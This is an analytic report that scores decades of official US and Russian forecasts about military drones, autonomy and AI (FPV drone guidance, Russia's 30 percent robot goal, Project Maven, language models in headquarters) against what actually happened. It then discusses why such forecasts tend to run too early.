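Nearly all of these drones were remotely piloted when the war began, and most still are. An FPV pilot depends on a radio link, which tends to fail as the drone nears its target. Jammers are often close to valuable targets, and a diving drone can lose its line of sight to the pilot in the last seconds.

Some drones now carry software for this final stretch. The pilot flies toward the target and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it, so the attack can continue without a link. In a September 2026 speech, General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking American officer, said "some" FPV drones used computer vision this way when they had no GPS or the link was cut (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*).

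This is a narrow kind of autonomy. A person has already found the target, identified it and decided to attack, so the software has much less to do than in the target recognition the Pentagon forecast in 2005. The Javelin, an anti-tank missile the US Army fielded in the 1990s, does something similar with an infrared image but costs hundreds of times as much as an FPV drone.

The most quoted evidence on how well the software works comes from Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS analyst who interviewed Ukrainian officials and drone makers. In March 2025 she reported that the software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The lower range is credible, since two researchers at RUSI, a London think tank, had estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. The higher range calls for more caution because it did not come from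 a controlled trial, makers had an interest in a high number, and results vary with the weather, the jamming and whether the target is moving.

Some indirect evidence also counts against it. If a modest extra cost reliably multiplied hits by four or more, both armies would have put the software on every drone as fast as they could. Bondar counted about 10,000 drones with AI guidance among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine contracted for in 2024, or about half a percent. The share has surely grown since, but Caine was still saying "some" 18 months after her report. Steckler (2026) concluded in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, drawing on interviews with members of the Ukrainian forces and others, that drones still need significant involvement from pilots.

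Fiber-optic control is an alternative to autonomy for drones that face jamming. Russian and Ukrainian forces both fly FPV drones that unreel a thin optical fiber, which carries the picture and the commands. Radio jamming can't disrupt this link, and the pilot sees the target until impact. The fiber limits range and can snag, but it needs no AI. Forecasters who expected jamming to force armies to adopt autonomy reasoned sensibly but overlooked this alternative.

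### Russia's 30 percent

Unlike Ukraine, Russia entered the war with a goal for military robots and a target date. In December 2014, Deputy Defense Minister Pavel Popov announced that the ministry had approved a military robotics program up to 2025, according to Sputnik's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014). A month earlier, the Russian news outlet RBC had reported in a headline that the ministry promised to raise the share of robots in the "armament structure" to 30 percent. FPRI (2022), an American research institute, traces the 30 percent figure to that report.

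Thirty percent of what, exactly, is hard to establish. The program is classified, as the analyst Samuel Bendett explained in a discussion published by CNAS (2020), and each retelling changed the wording:

- A Russian army journal expected robots to reach 30 percent of the army's weaponry and hardware, according to Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*.
- Defense Update made it 30 percent of "combat power" and counted remotely controlled machines.
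- FPRI also has "combat power", but describes it as "robotized, or partially or fully autonomous".
- The Congressional Research Service made it 30 percent of military equipment in 2020, and attached it to a modernization agenda from 2008.

Whether Russia met its target depends on how the target is worded. Putin said that in 2024 Russian troops received more than 4,000 armored weapons, 180 aircraft and helicopters, and the 1.5 million drones. Unmanned machines made up more than 99 percent of the items on that list, far above the target, but Russia missed it if only ground vehicles count. Defense Minister Andrei Belousov said that industry and volunteer groups delivered several hundred ground robots that year, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025). Even 900 would be only 18 percent of that year's armored weapons and ground robots combined, and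 a much smaller share of everything the army owned. Ukraine's forces received almost 15,000 ground robots in 2025, according to UNN's *3 million FPV drones delivered to the Defense Forces in 2025* (2025).

The goal is therefore too vague to score under the scoring rule. Congress at least wrote its one-third goal into a public law with definitions.

The ministry had in mind armed robots such as the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle with a cannon and anti-tank missiles, according to Defense Update's account from the time. Russia tried the Uran-9 in Syria, where it had what FPRI calls notable failures. The first Russian armed drone entered service only in late 2020, according to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*. The ground robots that Russia sent into combat in Ukraine came mostly from newer companies, and Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing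 combat ground robot fleet* describes the old Soviet-era arms makers as minor contributors. The target fell due in 2025, and that autumn Putin created a separate branch for unmanned systems, for a kind of drone force that the 2014 announcements hardly mentioned.

Russia may have partly borrowed the number. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) quotes a Russian specialist who wrote in 2016 that American forces expected robots to make up 30 percent of their combat vehicles by 2030. That looks like a garbled version of Congress's goal for 2015, which the Army had already missed. The specialist was writing two years after Russia set its target, so the quotation can't prove where the ministry got the idea.

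### Project Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The project's first job was to have software search the footage and flag people, vehicles and buildings for an analyst to check. By December, eight months later, a prototype built on commercial technology was working in combat, according to a Congressional Research Service report. The same report cites an internal Pentagon study that found an average of 91 months between the first analysis of options for a new system and its first operational use. The comparison somewhat favors Maven because a prototype is not a finished system, but that probably doesn't account for an elevenfold difference.

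Google supplied some of the early software and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specializes in combining data from different sources, became the main contractor. Most people now use "Maven" to mean Palantir's Maven Smart System, but the project also includes the recognition software that feeds it.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a targeting session in steps:

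1. The system gathers drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding it from 179 sources.
2. Recognition software draws a yellow box around anything that might be a target.
3. A person checks the label and selects the target.
4. The software ranks the aircraft and weapons that could reach it, by time, distance and fuel.
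5. The person orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff had previously done this with eight or nine separate systems and copied detections from one to the next by hand.

The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number has doubled every six months for over two years, and from that rate CSIS estimates about 80,000 users a year later. The growth rate comes from the supplier, but other evidence is consistent with it. According to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, the Army was preparing an eight-hour course for operators in early 2026 because units were receiving the software faster than anyone could train them.

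Maven achieved this without a secure place in the budget. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September (DefenseScoop, 2026). Every combatant command was already using it (Bloomberg, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). A forecaster who tracked only programs of record would have missed the most widely used military AI in the United States for its first nine years.

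### How fast and how accurate

CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and calls this ten times what was possible before. The tenfold comparison is doubtful because planners had time to prepare the opening list, and American forces also hit hundreds of targets on the first day of heavy bombing in Iraq in 2003 without software like this. Maven's biggest effect is probably on how many people targeting takes and how quickly they can add new targets once a war is under way.

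In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Unlike the 2003 cell, the corps faced no enemy fire, and the exercise organizers knew where the targets were.

Public evidence on Maven's accuracy is weak. Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the same corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. CSIS says performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" since the exercises, but it gives no newer error rate. It also says Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigor, but gives no measurements to support this.

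People are supposed to catch Maven's mistakes, and its speed makes this harder. A targeting officer told Manson that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Much of the two minutes may have been spent clicking between programs, so the time for thought need not have shrunk as much.

Faster strikes also exposed a munitions shortage. Stanley said the Iran war had shown that the Pentagon needed to plan operations using a 90-day picture of its munitions, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Steckler is less positive about the campaign than CSIS. He accepts that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes, but finds that it neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights.

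### Language models in headquarters

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached military staffs through the same software. In November 2024 Palantir and the AI company Anthropic agreed to put Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified networks, where it was the first leading commercial model to run. Staff can ask Claude questions in ordinary language, have it look for patterns in thousands of detections over time, and have it draft possible courses of action. It also helps with paperwork, such as deciding which intelligence the United States may share with an ally.

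According to news reports, American forces used Claude in the war with Iran and in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If both gains held across the whole process, targeting would be 50 times faster, which is hard to believe if a person approves each strike. The official may have meant only particular steps.

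When the Pentagon and Anthropic renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon wanted the right to "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Anthropic sued, with mixed results so far. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. By September 2026, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, offered tools from the same three suppliers.

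None of the roadmaps from 2005 to 2018 forecast language models in headquarters. This omission is understandable, because very few AI researchers in 2018 expected the models to be useful to a military staff within seven years. The dispute over terms was easier to foresee. Google's departure from Maven in 2018 had already shown planners that commercial suppliers could refuse some uses of their technology.

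### What the roadmaps did say

Several passages in the roadmaps came close to forecasting Maven. In 2005, Pentagon staff recommended target cueing close to what Maven did 12 years later, although they were thinking of equipment for a drone, and Maven's software went to analysts on the ground. Air Force planners were also right in 2009 that recognition software would have to learn.

The 2013 edition of the *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* came closest to the idea behind Maven. It identified the manpower needed to handle sensor data as a problem and called for automation that would deliver usable intelligence instead of raw footage, but it named no project to do this. The 2018 edition listed partnerships with private companies and cloud computing as near-term steps in AI. Maven was already in the field by then, so that entry was more a description of current practice than a forecast. The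 best forecast was still the British one of 2011, which looked to civilian photography.

The roadmaps anticipated less about small drones. The 2005 roadmap described networks of small target-finding aircraft, and thousands of hand-launched reconnaissance drones were soon in service, but nobody forecast that an army would use up small drones the way it uses artillery shells.

The planners were writing about unmanned vehicles for American forces, so headquarters software was outside their subject, and the United States itself did not buy small attack drones in large numbers until 2026. The FPV drone also owes its success to cheap manufacturing and remote control, so that success is weak evidence of how well the planners forecast autonomy. These are fair defenses of the planners, but a reader who took the documents as a guide to military AI in general could still have been misled.

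### Why plans built around vehicles missed it

The 2005 mission chart listed only jobs that crewed aircraft were already doing, so a new technology could appear on it only by replacing an existing aircraft. Maven replaced office software, printouts and analysts, and the FPV drone took over work from artillery and guided missiles, so the chart had no row for either.

Assumptions about price also made the forecasts less accurate. The 2005 roadmap estimated that a reliable drone costs about as much per pound as a crewed aircraft, which was reasonable for a drone that has to return. The estimate doesn't apply to a drone that flies once over a battlefield and may fail more often than it succeeds. If a $500 drone hits its target one time in five, each hit costs $2,500 on average, still far less than a guided missile.

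A 25-year roadmap also could not keep up with products on a commercial cycle. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies typically deliver new software in six to nine months, while the Pentagon issued its roadmaps every two to five years. The parts in an FPV drone came from makers of toys, phones and camera drones, who were not following any military plan. The roadmap staff extrapolated commercial processor speeds, but not the prices of small cameras or electric motors.

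The war then sped up development. In Russia, private drone schools added new models directly to their courses and passed pilots' complaints back to the engineers (CSIS, 2026). CSIS also finds that Russia stopped giving priority to a single automated command system for all its forces and turned to smaller programs for particular tasks at the front, such as controlling drones. Troops under fire needed these smaller programs, although official plans had favored the large system.

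Some of this was visible before the Pentagon published its last roadmap, which covers 2017 to 2042. Bendett (2017) observed in *Red Robots Rising* that Russia was using small, cheap drones in eastern Ukraine and Syria for jobs that Western forces gave to expensive ones. Islamic State fighters were dropping grenades from hobby drones over Mosul in the winter of 2016–17, more than a year before the roadmap came out.

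## What the cases share, where they differ and why the errors occur

The cases from 1983 to 2026 contain 37 official claims about unmanned vehicles, autonomous weapons and the computers behind them. Five have deadlines that have not yet passed, and five are too vague to score. Of the other 27, seven (26 percent) came true, and four (15 percent) came true on time.

| Type of claim | On time | Late | Demonstrated only | Not fielded | Still open | Too vague | Total |
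|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Surveillance | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Refueling and airlift | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Weapons | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Ground vehicles | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Numbers and pace of buying | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Planning and thinking software | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| All | 4 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 37 |

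"Surveillance" includes target recognition and the Air Force's plan to let one pilot run four drones. "Weapons" includes Congress's one-third goal for aircraft. Nobody issues supercomputers to combat units, so the two computing claims are judged by whether the machines existed before the deadline, at the forecast price where there was one. Both count as on time. DARPA's laboratory milestones are left out, as are a few recent or repeated dates that nobody can score yet.

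Some scores are close calls. A stricter judge would say that Project Maven's early software did not fulfill the 2005 forecast of target recognition, because it only flagged objects for analysts. That judge might also measure the $10,000 processor in ordinary instructions, which would leave that claim open. The score would then be 5 of 26, or 19 percent. A more generous judge would accept the Navy's readiness tool as battle management and count the drones that reached units after Replicator's deadline, for a score of 9 of 27, or 33 percent.

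The sample is small and hand-picked. Twenty of the 37 claims come from one document, the 2005 roadmap, and many of the misses have the same cause. J-UCAS, the joint combat drone, was the staff's example for three weapon missions, was supposed to supply aircraft for Congress's goal, and had its own goal on the autonomy chart. Its end in 2006 therefore accounts for about five of the nine weapon failures. A different selection could have found more successes. For example, the Pentagon had about 90 unmanned aircraft in 2002 and planned to have four times as many by 2010. By early 2006 it had more than 3,000, though that total probably includes hand-launched drones that the 2002 count left out.

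The next table sorts the claims by horizon, the number of years between publication and the end of the window. It has 25 claims instead of 27 because the two program goals on the autonomy chart had no window.

| Horizon | On time | Late | Demonstrated only | Not fielded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years or less | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 to 10 years | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 11 to 15 years | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
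| 16 years or more | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Of the 16 claims that looked ten years ahead or less, 6 came true (38 percent), compared with 1 of the 9 that looked further ahead (11 percent), a forecast of a processor's price. But 6 of those 9 were about weapons or ground vehicles, and all 5 shorter-range claims about them failed too, so the type of claim seems to matter at least as much as how far ahead it looks. The long-range claims have also had less time to come true late. If the Navy's tanker and the Air Force's wingman both reach their units in 2029, the long-range count will rise to 3 of 9.

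### What came true was already half built

Apart from the computers, the five claims that came true all relied on something that already existed. The Air Force put radio relays and signals sensors on Global Hawks it was already flying, and the Navy's Triton is a version of the same aircraft. The Air Force was already buying Reapers when it scheduled an all-Reaper fleet. Project Maven started with commercial software.

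Two promises failed even though they built on existing technology. The Air Force had already flown four Predators with one pilot when it promised an improved version, and Replicator bought attack drones that were already in production. The first promise failed because real missions needed a pilot's full attention, and the second largely because the factories were too small.

### Combat dates were too early

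The clearest bias in the sample is optimism about weapons. None of the nine weapon claims came true, and the record is still 0 of 5 if the five that depended on J-UCAS count as one. No combat machine on an official schedule arrived early.

Officials' forecasts were too early for machines that would fight capable enemies or make more of their own decisions. This bias does not apply to armed drones in general, because the United States flew armed Predators for years with a person steering and firing.

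One reason is that a recognition error does more harm in an attack than in surveillance, where an analyst can discard a bad detection. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who studies technology and national security, describes a test of an experimental target recognition program trained on a single missile seen at a slant. When the program had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, and it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) cites this test in listing Project Maven as a failure. That judgment is unfair to a system that every combatant command now uses, but the test is good evidence against letting such software fire by itself.

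### Processor forecasts held, but there are only two

The 2005 staff's two scored processor forecasts were either right or too cautious, but two forecasts from one document are weak evidence for a general rule.

Processors may have been easier to forecast than drones because chip makers had decades of steady improvement behind them and millions of civilian customers, so their progress did not depend on a vote in Congress. Military hardware does not follow the same pattern, as the shortfall in Global Hawk deliveries showed.

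### Planners foresaw vehicles better than software

Only six of the 37 claims are about software by itself, and three of those are too vague to score. The scores cannot measure this bias against standalone software, because the table includes only technologies that the roadmaps forecast. The evidence for the bias is what the roadmaps left out, mainly Maven and the language models that followed it.

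Lin lists other military software that would not have fit on a chart of aircraft missions. The Air Force program PANDA monitors thousands of parts on more than 3,000 aircraft and predicts which will fail. GAMECHANGER searches the Pentagon's policy documents. Lin calls these programs successes but mostly describes their purpose and does not measure how much they helped.

Lin also distinguishes artifacts, such as lasers and aircraft, from technologies that organize things that already exist, as the shipping container did for ships, cranes and trucks. Physics and production limit what artifacts can do. Defense entrepreneurs put AI in the second group. This helps to explain the omission, because a roadmap that lists vehicles has a row for each artifact but none for a better way of using them together.

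Some analysts working for the military saw the problem at the time. Ilachinski (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a study for the research center CNA, listed four gaps in the Pentagon's preparation for autonomy, including the mismatch between the pace of commercial innovation and that of military buying. He published it in October 2017, two months before Maven's software reached units in the field.

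Software forecasts can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Ilachinski's best example of software beating expectations is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated a champion at the board game Go in 2016. He writes that most experts had thought this was 15 to 20 years away. He cites no survey for that, and in 2014 at least one prominent Go programmer guessed ten years, which was still far too long. Vision researchers in the 1980s made the opposite error and expected progress too soon.

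### Demonstrations and deliveries

Ten claims got as far as a demonstration. For at least four of them, someone gave the demonstration before the window closed:

- the X-45A's mock attack on air defenses in 2005
- the X-47B's automated refueling in 2015
- the F-16 that stood in for a wingman in 2015 and 2017
- the MQ-28's missile shot in December 2025.

The 2005 staff generally distinguished a demonstration from a finished product, allowing about 15 years between the two. But they did not apply that rule to unmanned attack on air defenses, whose window closed five years after the mock attack.

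Their rule was also fairly good. The Navy's tanker refueled a fighter in 2021 and should reach its first unit in 2029, eight years later. Steckler gives two more examples. The MQ-8C, a robotic helicopter, first flew about a year after the Navy ordered it in 2012, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided in 2024 to give it up. Lockheed began testing the THAAD missile defense system in 1995, and the Army fielded it in 2008. The systems that did arrive therefore took 6 to 13 years to go from first tests to service.

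Other technologies never enter service. According to Lin, the Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity instead of explosives. It worked in tests, but its barrel wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power for rapid fire. The Navy canceled it in 2021.

### Eight barriers between a working machine and a unit

Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wrote his August 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment to explain why this takes so long. He sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as the main example. The table gives one of his examples for each group, alongside similar problems from the cases.

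| Barrier | Steckler's example | Similar trouble in the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models perform about 30 percent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | DARPA's land vehicle, the Army's navigation system |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, after units had begun leaving the drones behind | Air Force doubts about combat drones |
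| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices ran the purchase of the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for the munition | Replicator |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly blocked the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk | The doubtful 2027 drone budget |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers need alternatives to cheap Chinese parts | Replicator |
| Testing and evaluation | The MQ-8C needed six years of work after its first flight | The Navy's tanker |
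| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 put off an AI update for fear of using it in combat | Special forces juggling six to eight drone systems |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | None, because this slows use more than delivery |

The Shadow example comes from a first-hand account. The Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly because the squadron was committed to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing the end of the program, the Army was still publishing papers praising the idea. Anyone who estimated progress from the Army's publications would have been badly misled.

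Steckler does not measure how many years of delay each barrier causes, and his groups of barriers overlap, so his list does not show which ones cause the most delay. He also assumes that the Pentagon wants autonomous drones, but several of the older cases, including J-UCAS and the Army's ground robots, lacked a customer.

Steckler expects a major war to lower most of the barriers, and the evidence from Ukraine supports him. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it has since done so in as little as two weeks. The United States also moved quickly with LUCAS, a one-way attack drone copied from an Iranian design, which went from a $30 million contract in summer 2025 to combat in less than a year. But LUCAS is simple, cheap and based on a proven design, so it is weak evidence that a stealthy combat aircraft could arrive as fast. Without a war, even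 easy changes are slow. The Army, for example, took 12 years to settle on a new fitness test.

### The directive on autonomous weapons explains little of the delay

An obvious possible cause of the failed weapon forecasts is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human input.

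The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, the directive does not ban such weapons. The directive adds reviews by senior officials, three of whom must approve a covered weapon before formal development and three before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The requirement for "appropriate" human judgment is also loose, because the government has described the word as flexible.

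The directive cannot have caused most of the misses, because seven of the nine failed weapon claims concern programs that stopped before it appeared. J-UCAS ended in 2006, the Army's robotic helicopter lost its funding at about the same time, and the Air Force dropped the MQ-X nine months before the directive. The other two claims concern air combat and the wingman, and officials plan to leave the wingman's decision to fire with a person in any case. The directive also does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it cannot explain the late tanker or the Army's trucks.

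Policy may matter more from now on, by limiting how units use weapons they already have. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons could operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A forecaster counting autonomous weapons in service would miss these, although a policy change could quickly make them autonomous.

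Such a change may be coming. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review the policy every year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

### Why officials expect it to go faster

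Officials kept choosing early dates even though most of the barriers Steckler describes were visible in advance and the Pentagon had decades of late programs to learn from. Lin finds causes for this in psychology, culture and organization.

The planning fallacy is the psychological cause that best fits the cases. People plan a project around its best case and ignore how long similar projects took. That describes the 2005 staff, who wrote down the 15-year rule and then allowed five years, and the Army, which started Future Combat Systems before the technology was ready.

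Lin's cultural explanation is the military's "can-do" spirit, which is useful in battle but makes it awkward to say that a program will not work. He cites a RAND study in which managers of Future Combat Systems felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated. General James Abrahamson, who ran President Reagan's missile defense program, said in 1984 that "we can do just about anything, technically". The program spent tens of billions of dollars and deployed no defensive weapons.

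Organizational incentives also cause errors, because a manager whose program competes for money has little reason to be candid about its problems. Lin uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for predictions deliberately distorted to win approval or funds. He admits that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager believes the optimistic prediction, and that the effect may be the same either way.

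Clinton Kelly of DARPA knowingly set harder milestones than the vision researchers had proposed. The civilian staff who wrote the 2005 roadmap had much less to gain, since they ran no aircraft program and could not order any service to buy one, but their combat dates were still far too early. Misrepresentation therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the planning fallacy probably accounts for more of the error in the roadmaps.

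Lin also cites rivalry between the services, which have a reason to oversell because they compete for money and missions. I would expect overselling to produce forecast dates that are too early, but most of the cases don't fit that pattern.

The Air Force's leaders argued against an unmanned fighter, and the Army's preference for a more practical drone helped end the robotic helicopter program. Competition for money seems to have ended programs more often than it moved their planned dates earlier.

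Lin sums up the pattern with Amara's law, which says that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example is GPS. Government auditors criticized the project in 1977 because its users had not established a need for it, and portable receivers used in the 1991 Gulf War weighed eight kilograms. Almost every American vehicle and weapon now depends on GPS.

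The scores support only the first half of the law. If officials were too pessimistic about the long run, some of their distant dates should have been too late, but only one was, and it was for the price of a processor. The second half holds up better as a claim about how technology is used. Lin cites a remark by Kathleen Hicks, who launched Replicator, that electricity mattered to armies through radio and radar, not as a way to electrocute enemy troops. Similarly, the roadmaps predicted unmanned bombers too early and did not mention software that sorts targets at headquarters. But the law does not define when the short run ends, so it is hard to prove wrong and of little use for correcting a particular forecast.

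Lin's examples are biased toward failure, since rail guns and airborne lasers are famous partly because they disappointed. He does not count how often optimism proved right, and he accepts that nobody would start anything new without some of it. He recommends independent technical reviews and spending that follows proven progress. Future Combat Systems suggests that reviews are not enough by themselves. GAO published its doubts every year, but the Army kept to its plan until Gates stopped it. The Pentagon has since moved away from Lin's advice. In May 2025 it cut the staff of its independent testing office by nearly 74 percent, according to Steckler.

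### Objection: roadmaps are plans, not forecasts

According to its covering memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap* (2005) was meant to guide the department toward a "logical, systematic migration" of missions to unmanned aircraft. On this view, its dates are plans and shouldn't be scored as forecasts.

People in defense did use these documents as forecasts, however. Slides from 2010, published by the engineering society INCOSE, describe an unofficial project that used the "forecasts and conclusions" of the 2009 roadmap to decide which testing technology to invest in. Of the 27 scorable claims, 16 were forecasts, and six of those came true. None of the ten goals did. The remaining claim, a schedule, came true late. Officials may set goals high on purpose, but if so, readers have even less reason to rely on the dates.

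A better version of the objection is that a roadmap forecasts what technology will allow, so a demonstration should be enough. Counting all ten demonstrations as successes, regardless of when they took place, raises the total from 7 of 27 to 17 of 27, or 63 percent. For weapons, it rises from 0 of 9 to 4 of 9. Much of the record therefore depends on whether forecasts are judged by what engineers can demonstrate or by what soldiers will have. Several of the demonstrations were easy, though, because they used simulated enemies or a cooperative target.

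### Objection: cancellations are political choices

At least 11 of the 20 claims that have not come true depended on a program that the government canceled. If a cancellation is not evidence of a bad forecast, these 11 should be excluded, leaving 16 claims, of which 7 came true (44 percent) and 4 came true on time (25 percent). This raises the roadmaps' success rate, but more than half of the remaining claims still have not come true.

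Excluding every canceled program is too generous to the roadmaps, because some cancellations were judgments about the technology or the idea. Robert Gates ended the Airborne Laser, a missile-killing laser on a Boeing 747, because it would have needed a fleet of 747s circling inside enemy airspace. Ambitious weapons are often canceled, so assuming that every program will survive is a forecasting error. Politics can also help a drone, as when Congress kept the Global Hawk flying against the Air Force's wishes.

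### Objection: secret systems hide successes

According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed autonomous weapons. The Air Force has also flown stealthy reconnaissance drones in secret, so an undisclosed strike drone could exist.

Only a large secret would change the overall result. If the Air Force had secretly fielded a drone that satisfied the claims for attacking air defenses, for penetrating strike and for the aircraft that combines the two, the total would rise only to 10 of 27, or 37 percent. The Air Force kept the F-117 secret for about five years after its first unit was ready in 1983, while a strike drone that met the 2010–15 window would have had to stay hidden for at least 11. Secrecy can hardly explain the other failures, because the military would have had to hide a third of the Army's combat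 vehicles or thousands of trucks and small drones in ordinary units.

Secrecy also hides failures. If the Air Force started a secret combat drone program and canceled it, the count omits it too, and outsiders can't tell whether the hidden successes outnumber the hidden cancellations. Congress should be better placed to judge, because the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

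## Studies of forecasting accuracy and how to correct a roadmap's dates

Seven of the 27 scorable claims in the official plans (26 percent) came true. Two senior scientists at the US Army's research laboratory reported in 2018 that forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020 were about 76 percent accurate. Those forecasts looked 20 to 30 years ahead, further than most of the official claims did, so if anything they should have been less accurate.

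The difference comes mostly from what each count treats as a success. Working it out also suggests a way to correct a roadmap's dates.

### The Army scientists' 76 percent

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took their forecasts from five sources: a novel by an Army intelligence officer, a news magazine article, a think tank report, an Army study group's findings, and a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution. They condensed these into 81 short statements, such as that a tank would fire laser-guided ammunition.

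Ten Army scientists with doctorates then scored the statements in their own fields, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". Each statement got 4 to 10 scores. Where the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the people who knew the field best. The final scores averaged 0.76.

They also offered two more generous measures. Sixty-six of the 81 statements (81 percent) scored at least 0.5, and 72 (89 percent) pointed to a line of research that had made progress and was still active. The last of these is a very low bar, since a laboratory can keep a line of research active for decades without producing a weapon. In 2025 the two scientists restated the result for NATO's staff college as "76% or better", in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*

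The average hides large differences between kinds of technology:

| Kind of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against targets in plain view | 0.50 |

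The 38 forecasts about information scored 0.87 on average, and the 43 about physical things scored 0.65. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as a success, 36 of the 38 information forecasts succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 tries. With a stricter cutoff, the probability that the gap arose by chance is about 1 in 30.

### Computers were the easy part in other studies too

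In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, while those in each of the other eight fields, including defense, were at most 50 percent correct.

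Albright's explanation was that the computing trends were already visible in 1967. Computers were steadily getting better and cheaper, so forecasters only had to assume the trend would continue. Pentagon staff did much the same with processors in 2005, and the dates they set for them were either right or too late.

O'Hanlon's book, published in 2000, covers 29 military technologies and rates how fast each would advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant an improvement of up to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do things they could not attempt before. He expected a revolution only in computer hardware and software. O’Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, went back and graded himself:

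| Rating in 2000 | Technologies | Still right in 2018 | What he changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | Raised radar and missiles to high |
| High | 8 | 0 | Lowered seven to moderate, raised robotics to revolutionary |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | Nothing |

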